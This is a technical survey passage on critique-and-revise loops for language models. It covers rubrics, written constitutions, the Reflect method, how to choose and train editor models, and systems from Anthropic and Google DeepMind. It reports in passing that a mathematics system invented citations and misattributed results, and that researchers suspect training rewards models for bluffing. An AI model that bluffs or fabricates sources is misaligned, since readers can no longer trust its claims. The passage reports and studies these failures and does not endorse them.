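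A rubric has a different weakness in that it repeats any error in its source material. These rubrics came from the tools' documentation. When the researchers cut half of each tool's description, GPT-4o succeeded on 55% of tasks with the loop and 37% without it. When they instead replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones, it succeeded on 42% with the loop and 60% without, because the loop rewrote correct calls to match the wrong names. Similarly, a rubric based on an out-of-date returns policy would lead the loop to replace correct details in a refund reply with outdated ones.

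An editor given an open request judges by the standards it learned in training. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first ran Self-Refine with its original prompts and found that the model sometimes criticised answers for lacking general helpfulness or harmlessness instead of applying the principles they wanted. The editor will therefore tend to look for the faults its developer cared about. An open request may be enough to catch rudeness, but it will not enforce a shop's house rules.

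Adding criteria takes little work. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models improve their answers, uses almost the same prompt with and without criteria. The version with criteria includes a checklist and tells the model not to structure its response as answers to it. That instruction is a useful precaution in any loop where the writer can see the standard.

### Rubrics written for each request

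In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a rubric for each question-answer pair. The rubrics average about eight criteria, which cover the writing, the correctness of the answer and the consistency of its reasoning. For each criterion, the model describes what every score from 0 to 5 would mean for that answer. A second model then takes one criterion at a time and produces a score, a reason, a specific edit and a rewritten answer. For example, one edit inserts a step before the conclusion to apply the condition that a quantity cannot be negative.

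Human raters compared these tailored rubrics with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 question-and-answer pairs. On a five-point scale, they gave the tailored rubrics 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, and the fixed list 3.33 and 4.03. Most of the advantage therefore came from leaving out criteria that did not apply. The rewrites were better than the original answer in 73.2% of cases and worse in 6.7%.

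Du and colleagues fine-tuned both of CriticGen's models on examples labelled by GPT-5, using more than a million for the second model, so CriticGen is not a prompted loop. But most of the benefit seems to be available without that training. Ministral 3 14B, an open model without it, improved 73.8% of answers when given the same criteria, and the base model for this version of CriticGen improved 69.5%. GPT-5 also judged each rewrite, but only on the criterion used to produce it, so a gain on one criterion could hide a loss on another. All the training questions came from collections of reasoning problems.

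The same model improved 73.5% of answers when trained to give a score, a reason and an edit before rewriting, and 62.4% when trained to rewrite directly. This is better evidence for critiques than Bai and colleagues found in Constitutional AI, where large models revised equally well without them, although the two versions here also differed in their training.

CriticGen's rubric depends on the answer as well as the question. If the loop writes a new rubric for every revision, the writer can fix everything on the old rubric and then be judged against a different one. LeVine and colleagues made the safer choice of generating the rubric from the task and documentation alone and keeping it unchanged until the loop ended.

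Model-written rubrics also leave things out. *C2* (2026) examined 80 rubrics from an untrained model with 8 billion parameters and found that 21% lacked key constraints and 26% contained irrelevant criteria. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a user asks for a program that cannot work. The human rubric requires the answer to say that it can't. The model's rubric checks for particular software libraries, so it fails an honest refusal for "missing code" and passes an invented solution.

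Human guidance helps with this problem. Of the methods compared in *RubricBench*, the one that started from broad human-written criteria recovered the largest share of the criteria in the human rubrics, though still only 53.8%. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that showing a model a few example rubrics helped modestly, and that retrieving rubrics for similar questions helped more. Even a few dozen good rubrics are worth keeping for this purpose.

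The editor's standard can be as simple as a list of yes/no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method called TICK that turns each instruction into such a list and uses the answers to guide revision. Human evaluators agreed with each other considerably more when they had the lists. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit for making them, lets users weight each question from 0 to 100 and can derive questions from user feedback, so a shop could start with its customers' complaints.

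### Writing principles an editor can check

A constitution has to work for requests its writers have not seen, which makes vague wording tempting. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

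One of the worst rules required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things. The models disagreed about it in over 85% of cases because it was unclear whether a response on an unrelated subject, such as a soup recipe, had to recognise that right.

He and colleagues measured disagreement on each conversation by the entropy of the verdicts:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

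Here $p(y)$ is the share of judges that give verdict $y$. If all five agree, $H$ is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. A team can do the same with its own rules by having several models judge about twenty old drafts, then rewriting the rules with the highest entropy. Low entropy shows only that the models read a rule the same way, so someone still has to check that it is the intended reading.

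Each principle should make one demand, so that the editor can judge it separately. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) used a model to split people's statements of what they want from AI into separate principles. One person wanted a model to be friendly, to avoid vile or unethical responses and to remember earlier conversations. An editor would have no use for this as a single principle, because a draft can be friendly and still take no account of what the user said yesterday.

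Principles also work better when they describe an action. *C3AI* (2025) found that principles about traits, such as "Be a reliable assistant", were 5% less likely to match people's choices than principles about behaviour, such as "Provide a reliable response". The difference is small, though, and neither wording specifies what an editor should look for. Examples of how people have judged particular cases help more. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a word like "just" gives a model almost no instruction, and that principles need a collection of such decisions, much as a court relies on precedents.

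Suppose the shop adds a fifth rule, "Be responsive to the customer's concerns." One editor might ask for more sympathy and another for an answer about the postage. A version that an editor can check would be:

> Rule 5: Answer every question the customer asks.
> Applies when: the message contains a question, with or without a question mark.
> Breach: the customer asks whether she has to pay the postage, and the reply says only "Please post the kettle back to us."
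> Complies: "The attached prepaid label covers the postage."
> Decided case: "Please post it back using the attached prepaid label" also complies, because a prepaid label means she pays nothing.
> Priority: below rule 2 (promise nothing beyond the policy), above rule 4 (60 words).

The decided case is there because the reply to Ms Ortega ended with exactly that sentence, and a reasonable editor could have ruled either way. Under the priority line, a reply can run to 65 words if it needs them to answer her, but it can't invent a promise.

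Another way to reduce disagreement is to tell the editor how to read the rules. He et al. tried twelve instructions modelled on the ones lawyers use, such as to read a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules they tested, judges given no instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most. Agreement improved on some rules under almost any instruction and on others under only a few, so the instructions need to be tested on each rule.

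A team without preference data can still ask people for reasons. *Beyond Preferences* gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two models reply that they do not understand, and the annotator prefers the longer reply. From that choice alone, one might wrongly infer a principle favoring detail, but the annotator wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive when it asked for English. A few dozen comments like this could help someone writing a constitution more than a much larger number of bare preferences.

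### Conflicts and long lists

A plain list of principles does not specify which one takes priority when two conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) points out that a model applying such a list will supply its own ranking. The paper proposes applying the same principles in several ways, for example by majority vote and by letting the most reliable applicable principle decide, and checking how often the results differ. Frequent differences mean that the constitution leaves too much unspecified.

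The length of the list can also affect the verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. They compared each model's verdict on the whole list with its verdicts on the rules one at a time. In one conversation, a user asks about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the AI suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the whole list.

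The two methods disagreed in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. When the verdict on a rule changed, models were almost always more lenient when they saw the full list. Some of the increase in disagreement comes from running more checks. If each separate check raises a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one will occur in 2% of conversations with two rules and 44% with 57. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be creative", which a sensible reader would often ignore. Shifts on rules meant to be absolute, such as staying within the agreed scope of a task, were more worrying.

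Making the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced the disagreement for three models and increased it for two. Changing the rules was more promising. Liao and colleagues had a model rewrite the rules repeatedly to remove ambiguity, and in each of the two best versions it had added explicit priorities and exemptions. With these versions, 18% and 21% of new conversations changed from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% changed the other way.

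This is a reason to keep the constitution short in a critique loop. One call can cover a handful of rules, but a rule that must never be broken should have its own call.

### Reflect: score first, then revise

Bell and colleagues built Reflect to apply a constitution without any training. One model does all the work.

1. The model answers the request with the whole constitution in its prompt.
2. In a new call, it scores its answer on every principle from 1 to 5.
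3. If any score is below a threshold $\tau$, a further call criticises the answer and revises it. Otherwise the user gets the first answer.

With $s_i$ as the score on principle $i$, the loop revises when

$$\min_i s_i < \tau$$

The researchers set $\tau$ at 3 and apply it to the lowest score, so a score of 1 or 2 on any principle triggers a revision. A rule based on the average would let through a draft that gets 5 on eleven principles and 1 on the twelfth, because its average is 4.67.

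In the paper's illustration, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect the family. The first answer lists licensed dealers and recommends checking local law. The model scores this answer 2 for considering all cultural perspectives and at least 3 on every other criterion. Its critique is that people differ over whether guns are a tradition or a danger, and the revision adds this point. The model writes the critique and then the revision in a single call, so it can use the critique when revising. The prompt for that call includes a worked example. The loop can repeat, but all the reported results use a single round.

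Bell and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral-7B on 500 prompts each from SafeRLHF, which has single questions, and HH-RLHF, which has longer conversations. Both datasets contain many attempts to provoke bad answers. The constitution for SafeRLHF had 12 principles and the one for HH-RLHF had 10. The larger GPT-4.1 judged every answer, scoring it from 1 to 5 on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table compares the model's first answer with Reflect's final one.

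| Dataset | Model | Average score | Violation rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.55 → 4.65 | 7.7 → 3.5 |
| SafeRLHF | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 → 4.16 | 47.3 → 13.3 |
| SafeRLHF | Mistral-7B | 4.59 → 4.63 | 4.0 → 2.9 |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4.1-mini | 4.22 → 4.60 | 10.4 → 2.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 → 4.41 | 16.9 → 6.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral-7B | 3.96 → 4.18 | 13.8 → 7.7 |

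The writer already had the constitution in its prompt when it wrote the first answers, so these gains are in addition to the gain from telling it the rules. That gain is also large, since GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 1.68 on the SafeRLHF principles without the constitution in its prompt.

### Why the average hardly moves

For GPT-4.1-mini on SafeRLHF, violations fell by more than half while the average score rose by only 0.098. (Bell and colleagues write that it rose by less than 0.01, but their table gives the larger figure.) The two results are compatible because violations were rare to begin with. Five hundred answers and 12 principles make 6,000 judgements, of which about 463 were violations before the loop and 207 after it. If the 256 repaired judgements account for the whole change, each rose by about 2.3 points, for example from 2 to slightly above 4. Spread over all 6,000 judgements,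 that is

$$\frac{256}{6000}\times 2.3 \approx 0.098$$

Claude's average on the same prompts rose by 1.26 because nearly half its judgements had been violations. Where violations are rare but serious, the violation rate is a more useful measure than the average. The rate also needs converting to violations per answer, because 13.3% over 12 principles means Claude's revised answers still broke about 1.6 principles each.

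### How far to trust these results

GPT-4.1 judged a smaller model of its own family and may have favoured that model's style, but this cannot explain all of the improvement, since Claude and Mistral improved too. Bell and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate a sample of answers. The judge agreed with them on whether an answer violated a principle 89% of the time for one constitution and 81% for the other, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. High agreement is weaker evidence when violations are rare, though, because two judges who each reported violations at random 5% of the time would still agree in about 90% of cases.

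The constitutions are a bigger limitation. The researchers chose principles that the models had not been trained to follow, including gentle humour, postcolonial critique and references to major events in US history. This shows that a loop can enforce unfamiliar rules. But many of these rules only require an answer to include something, so an omission is easy to spot and repair. A principle about fairness or accuracy would probably be harder to enforce. Bell and colleagues suspect that their judge favours answers that mention each principle explicitly.

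Following such rules doesn't necessarily make an answer good either, because an editor will enforce a bad rule as readily as a good one. When a parent asked how to get a child to do chores, the revision brought in the Great Depression. When a user asked for ways to cause psychological harm online, the model had already declined, and the revision added a joke about a dinner guest who juggles knives. Both changes made the answers comply better with the constitution, but it is doubtful that either helped the reader.

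The written standard did not override the model's earlier training. When the researchers replaced a principle of harmlessness with one of harmfulness, the answers became more combative, but the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests.

### When the draft already complies

The scoring step in Reflect saves model calls and protects good drafts from needless changes. Bell and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare Reflect with a version of Self-Refine that they had adapted to use a constitution. On SafeRLHF, the adapted Self-Refine cut violations to 1.8% after one cycle and 1.4% after the full procedure, compared with 3.5% for Reflect, but it used far more tokens.

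The order reversed with an easier constitution that required only honest, helpful and harmless answers. The first answers had a violation rate of just 0.27%. Reflect lowered it to 0.20%, while the adapted Self-Refine raised it to 0.60% after one cycle and 0.53% after the full procedure. If the test used 500 prompts and three principles, these rates amount to 4 violations at the start, 3 with Reflect, and 9 then 8 with Self-Refine. Differences that small could be chance, though the rise with Self-Refine fits the evidence from other loops that revising a sound answer can damage it.

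The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to revise a good draft or to accept a faulty one. Reflect's scoring step tends to flag principles that the judge considers satisfied, which leads to unnecessary revisions. A lower threshold would avoid some of them but let more faulty drafts through. The scores only have to be accurate at the point where the loop stops. LeVine and colleagues found that the small model Gemma 4 26B was poor at rating middling programs, yet 87% of the programs it gave the top score of 10 worked. Reading a sample of the drafts that passed is the simplest way to find out whether a threshold is too lenient.

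## Choosing the editor model

A critique loop can improve an answer only if the editor detects faults that the writer could not avoid. The editor doesn't always have to be more capable than the writer, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it, even for the same model. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that may get "What is the capital of France?" wrong but still answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly.

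Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, turn the idea into a number. Suppose a writer's answers are right with probability $g$, and an editor approves right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If the writer keeps trying until the editor approves an answer, the share of right answers changes by

$$\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,b}\;-\;g$$

If a writer is right 60% of the time and the editor approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 82% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the editor also approves 90% of the wrong answers, the gain is zero. When Lu and colleagues let 144 pairs of models make up to ten attempts per problem, this calculation predicted the actual gains well.

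The formula covers only the editor's verdict. In a critique loop, the editor also has to describe what is wrong, and the writer has to be able to fix it.

### Where checking is easier than writing

Checking is usually much easier than writing when a task has explicit rules or a test. A working program may take hours to write and a second to run, and anyone can count the words in a refund reply. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that writing a mathematical argument requires finding a whole chain of deductions that fit together, while checking it only requires seeing whether each step follows. Lu and colleagues used nine kinds of test, and an editor improved results most on those involving mathematics or logic.

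Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows. Anyone can draw two networks with different structures, but it can be hard to tell whether two large networks drawn by someone else are the same network with different labels. Similarly, a model can write a plausible summary of a long contract much faster than anyone can check it against the contract.

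For facts, the gap between recognising an answer and producing it depends on how much the model saw in training. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and later training on other material weakened recognition less than production. An editor can therefore catch some factual errors that the same model would make as a writer, but not errors about facts that barely appeared in training. Davidson and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For poorly covered events, the models could neither give the answer nor recognise it, and they never became reliable at both even for recent lottery draws.

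Changed facts are a subtler problem. After training on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked directly but still confirmed the old one when shown it. An editor could therefore approve last year's postage price in a draft, even though it would have written this year's. The remedy is to give the editor the source, as the shop did with its returns policy.

Taste is the least certain case. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, so there is some gap between how well they judge and how well they write. But that preference can't be checked against a correct answer, and an editor's taste may differ from the reader's. Sometimes the editor also lacks the sense it needs. In one of Anthropic's coding projects, a loop built a music program, and the editor's feedback on the music was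 of limited use because the model can't hear.

### Editors that need no training

A team can use the writer itself as the editor, a different model of similar strength, a stronger model, or a model trained for the job. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried versions of all four on the same three sets of programming problems: CodeContests (hard competition problems), LiveCodeBench (more recent ones) and MBPP+ (short exercises). The table gives the percentage of programs that passed every test, first without an editor and then after up to five rounds with one. The editors could not see the tests.

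| Writer | Editor | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 7.9 | 30.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Itself | 9.2 | 29.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4o | 12.5 | 32.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.2 | 33.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | None | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | Itself | 20.6 | 35.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder | 19.5 | 35.5 | 76.1 |
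| GPT-4o | Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 25.5 | 34.1 | 77.9 |

Using the same model in a fresh context is the simplest choice, since it adds calls but no new supplier or software, but it did little here. In the first round on CodeContests, when Qwen revised its programs using its own criticism, it fixed only about one in forty of the wrong ones and broke nearly one in four of the right ones. The score still rose slightly, from 7.9% to 8.4%, because far more programs were wrong than right at the start. On MBPP+, where most first answers were right, five rounds with any untrained editor lowered the score.

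A different model of similar strength costs about the same per call, though using one may mean sending customers' data to a second company. Lu and colleagues give the best evidence for using a different model. Across 37 models, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another family of models. More capable models were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work while drafting, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

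These results concern verdicts. When the editor has to write a critique, the programming table offers weaker support for using one from another model family. Qwen and GPT-4o were about equally good writers on LiveCodeBench and MBPP+. With GPT-4o as its editor instead of itself, Qwen did three points better on LiveCodeBench but worse on MBPP+. GPT-4o hardly benefited from having Qwen as its editor on either benchmark. An editor from another family is worth a trial because it is easy to try, but the gain may be small.

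GPT-4o was much stronger than Qwen on CodeContests. Qwen solved 12.5% of the problems with GPT-4o as its editor and 9.2% as its own editor, but GPT-4o alone solved 20.6% at the first attempt. If a stronger model is available, the obvious thing to try is having it write the answer. A strong editor with a weaker writer makes more sense when the writer can handle most requests alone, or when the answers are long and the critiques short, so that the expensive model produces little text.

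The writer also has to be able to use the editor's advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) changed the editor and the writer one at a time on 1,000 writing tasks. Larger editors wrote critiques that an LLM judge rated more highly, but the resulting revisions were hardly better. When larger and smaller writers received the same critique, the larger ones followed it more closely and improved their drafts more.

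An editor can also be too weak. In a preliminary test, Xie and colleagues paired writers and untrained editors of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and showed the editors the results of running each program. The smallest editor never improved any writer's score. The largest editor raised the largest writer's score by 50%. But judging by the reported percentages, each writer probably solved only about ten problems at first, so a single problem changes the improvement by about ten percentage points.

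### What to reward when training an editor

Training an editor requires a definition of a good critique. One approach is to imitate critiques people have written, and another is to reward critiques that a judge finds convincing. Rewarding the editor when the writer's next version improves has produced better results.

Akyürek and colleagues did this in 2023 with the editor they built for GPT-3. They first trained it to imitate example critiques, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that measured how close GPT-3's revised answer came to a reference answer. With an editor trained only by imitation, GPT-3 got 38.9% of the alphabetical lists exactly right, far fewer than without an editor. The example critiques described errors that a program had introduced, and GPT-3 made different ones. The editor improved on GPT-3's own lists only after reinforcement learning, and then only slightly.

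A second task was to plan everyday activities, where a useful critique might be that you have to open a dishwasher's soap dispenser before putting soap in it. Measured by word overlap with good plans, GPT-3 scored 15.8 when told only to improve its answer, 19.4 with critiques from the imitation-trained editor, 22.1 after the editor was trained with reinforcement learning, and 40.7 with human critiques. The trained editor's critiques helped much less than human ones, though it had only 253 planning examples to learn from.

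Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, applies the same principle to code, where tests make the reward exact. They used 18,820 programming problems that came with tests. To produce example critiques, they ran each draft and let a model comment on it with the results in view. They then trained the editor to write those comments without seeing the results. In the reinforcement learning stage, the editor writes several critiques of one draft and the writer revises the draft once for each. A revision $y_i$ that passes all the tests earns a reward $R(y_i)$ of 1, and any other earns 0. The training signal for the critique behind it is

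$$A_i=\frac{R(y_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that draft. If one critique in four leads to a working program, its signal is about +1.7 and the others get −0.6. If all four fail or all four succeed, the editor learns nothing from that draft.

After the imitation stage alone, the editor was no more useful than an untrained one. It repaired 3.5% of all CodeContests programs and broke 3.0%. After reinforcement learning, it repaired 4.7% and broke 0.9%, which raised the score from 7.9% to 11.8% in one round. Much of the improvement over the imitation stage came from breaking fewer working programs.

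Xie and colleagues describe the effect of further rounds with a simple model. Let $p_t$ be the share of programs that are right after $t$ rounds, $h$ the chance that a right program stays right, and $f$ the chance that a wrong one gets fixed. Then

$$p_{t+1}=h\,p_t+f\,(1-p_t)$$

If both chances stay constant, the share of correct programs settles at $f/(1-h+f)$. That is 33% for an editor with $h=0.7$ and $f=0.15$, and 75% for one with $h=0.9$ and $f=0.3$. In its first round, the trained editor had an $h$ of about 0.89 and an $f$ of about 0.05. At those rates, 22% of programs would have been correct after five rounds, but only 16.2% were, presumably because the editor fixed the easiest faults first.

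The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of up to 106.1%, comes from that 16.2%. In absolute terms, the score rose about 8 points, from 7.88% to 16.24%, on problems the writer nearly always failed. The gain was 3 points on LiveCodeBench and less than 1 on MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, programs written with the trained editor's help also timed out more often (16.6%, against 10.5% for first answers).

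An untrained editor that could read test results reached 11.8% on CodeContests in one round, the same as the trained editor, which could not see them. Anyone who can run tests inside the loop therefore has reason to try this setup before training anything.

### Rewards for tasks without tests

Most writing has no tests, so the reward has to come from a judge. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their method RCO. For each draft the editor writes four critiques, and the writer makes five revisions from each. A critique's reward is the share of its revisions that a judge model prefers to the draft:

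$$\text{reward}(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j$$

$M$ is the number of revisions, and $s_j$ is 1 if the judge prefers revision $j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. A critique that leads to three better revisions, one tie and one worse revision scores 0.7. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, because models can favour whichever answer comes first.

The training set had 8,000 drafts covering dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. GPT-4 compared revisions with their drafts on new prompts, and the win rate counted each tie as half a win.

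| Editor | Revisions preferred, % | Quality, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 75.8 | 6.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on critiques a judge preferred | 72.9 | 6.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with RCO | 84.3 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 82.2 | 6.44 |

The first drafts had an average quality score of 5.25. Training the small editor to write critiques that a judge liked made it less useful, while training it on the revisions, a method called RCO, made it slightly better than a model nearly nine times its size. Yu and colleagues also trained four other editors. For these, rewarding critiques that a judge liked raised the share of preferred revisions by 0 to 10 points, and RCO raised it more in every case.

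Judging only the revision can give the editor undeserved credit, because a capable writer may ignore a poor critique and improve the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues addressed this in August 2026 with a judge that reads the request, draft, critique and revision together. The judge checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. It then gives a single score from 1 to 10, which serves as the reward.

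They tested the result on the WritingBench benchmark. In each row of the table below, Qwen3-8B revises the same set of its own drafts once, and only the feedback it receives differs. The drafts averaged 72.33 before revision.

| Feedback to the writer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A critique of some other draft | +0.55 |
| None, only a request to revise | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| Untrained editor, 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
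| 8-billion editor rewarded for convincing critiques | +1.90 |
| 8-billion editor rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| 8-billion editor with the combined reward | +2.78 |

This is one of the cleaner tests of whether critiques have any effect, for which Bai et al. and Saunders et al. had found little evidence in 2022. A critique from a large untrained editor added only half a point over the writer simply trying again. The best trained editor added 1.8 points, and this advantage disappeared when its critiques were matched to the wrong drafts, so the writer was using their content. The rewards don't seem to depend heavily on which model gave them, since Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique as the original judge for 89.5% of 200 prompts.

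Kim and colleagues then trained the writer as well. They alternated between updating the editor and using DPO to train the writer to favor its revised answers over its drafts. After three rounds, the writer scored 76.72 on WritingBench, compared with 75.96 when they trained the editor only once. Both scores are for the trained writer's first answers, without an editor. A loop that doesn't train the writer would probably gain closer to the 2.78 points in the table.

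### Learning from human feedback and edits

A team can also pay people to write examples of good criticism. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest project of this kind, recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries and regions. For each answer, three to five people briefly explained how helpful it was and why. Other annotators then rewrote some of the answers to follow the feedback. After cleaning, the dataset had 81,642 answers with feedback and 14,461 with human revisions.

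Wang and colleagues used this data to fine-tune two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one as the editor and one as a dedicated reviser, so the original writer only produces the draft. At first the reviser returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback listed clear faults. This is probably because human revisions leave most of the text alone, so a model can imitate them fairly well by copying the draft. To correct this, the team trained a reward model on 3,274 sets of good and bad revisions and used it to train the reviser with reinforcement learning.

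They tested the system on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests that a judge model scores out of 100.

| System | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, first answer | 85.0 |
| The same model also criticises and revises | 84.6 |
| Trained editor, original writer revises | 85.4 |
| Trained editor and trained reviser | 87.0 |

A two-point gain is within the margin of error, about 1.5 points either way for each score. The gain was clear for a weaker writer, Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 62.4 to 74.8. Prompting the stronger model to do all three jobs made its answers 63% longer on another test, partly because its feedback repeatedly included requests for more detail, but did not improve its Arena Hard score.

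The editor's feedback helped only on hard requests. Wang and colleagues trained another reviser without feedback. It scored two points lower on Arena Hard than a comparable reviser that had feedback, but three points higher on AlpacaEval, which has simpler requests, such as how the US states got their names.

The paper's best-known result, 92.7 on Arena Hard, required about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer. The writer produces eight drafts, the editor supplies about sixteen usable pieces of feedback on each, and another model picks the best revised answer. Choosing the best of 16 ordinary answers uses a similar number of tokens and scored 88.5, while the full system scored 91.0 with the same selection model and 92.7 with a newer one. When people compared the full system with the plain writer on 44 prompts, they preferred the full system on 16, preferred the plain writer on 7 and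 saw little difference on 21.

### Data for the editor, and reuse across writers

Training an editor brings back the need for data that the loop was supposed to avoid. Akyürek and colleagues needed critiques and reference answers, Xie and colleagues needed problems with tests, and Wang and colleagues needed thousands of annotators. Yu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues needed only prompts and a judge model, so their methods are the most realistic for a team with no labels. But the editor then learns the judge's preferences, much as a model does in RLAIF, and someone still has to train and host it.

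One editor can work with several writers, including commercial models with closed weights, such as GPT-3. Xie and colleagues trained their editor with Qwen as the writer, and it raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, even though GPT-4o was much better at programming than Qwen. The training doesn't always transfer this well. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did slightly better with the untrained Qwen editor than with the trained one.

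An editor helps a writer more if the two were trained together. Kim and colleagues trained three editors, each to help a different writer, and used all three to create training data for Qwen3-8B. The editor trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, while the editors trained with two smaller models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. A company that replaces its writer every few months would probably get most of the benefit from an old editor, but it should test the new pair each time.

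### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind use

In the best-documented systems from large laboratories in 2026, the editors are general models, and the developers put their effort into prompts and tools. In Anthropic's system for building applications, a planner turns a short request into a specification, a writer produces the code, and the editor opens the running application and clicks through it as a user would. Before each stage, the writer and editor agree on what the finished work must do. The stage for the level editor of a video-game maker had 27 such criteria. A stage fails if the work falls below the threshold on any of the broader grading criteria, and the writer then receives detailed feedback.

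Claude Opus 4.5 working alone built a game maker in which the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system built one in which the game was playable, at more than 20 times the cost. Each was run only once, and the full system also had a planner that added many features, so the comparison can't show how much the editor contributed. The editor's reports on the music program are more informative. It found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. These faults are much easier to notice by using the program than by reading thousands of lines of code.

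Google DeepMind's mathematics system, Aletheia, uses the same underlying model for every role. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes the process. A generator writes a proof and a verifier looks for flaws. If the flaws are minor, a reviser repairs the proof and the verifier checks it again. If they are critical, the generator starts over. The process ends when the verifier approves a proof or the attempts run out. Restarting keeps the system from revising a proof that can't be repaired, which is sensible in any loop whose answers can be fundamentally wrong.

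In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used the same model as writer and editor in their system, Aletheia, because the model recognised flaws it had missed while writing when it saw the finished proof without its earlier reasoning. They suggest that training may reward the model for bluffing, or that a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems, higher than the base model scored without the loop at any amount of computation they tried. This is much better evidence for using the same model as editor than the programming results with Qwen, and it comes from a far stronger model on a task where checking is easier than writing.

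The verifier is also useful when no answer passes, because the system can then decline to answer. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right. A mathematician who has to check every proof by hand may well prefer that to a full set of less reliable answers.

The model was still unreliable on facts outside the proof. Without web search, it invented papers to cite. After training with search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for results they don't contain. In one case, it attributed a "classical result" on prime factors to a real 1976 paper, but the result can't be found there.

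Similar systems can work with other companies' models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a loop that checks and refines solutions. With models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the models solved without it. The paper also reports that Aletheia solved six of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published.

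Critique loops were common in mathematics by November 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checker that splits the editor's job between one agent that flags possible errors and another that decides whether they are real. This should reduce false alarms but requires more model calls. In Danus, several agents share a collection of established facts, and a separate model reviews each new entry. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that such a review is not a formal proof check. If the reviewer approves a false statement, the other agents may build on it.

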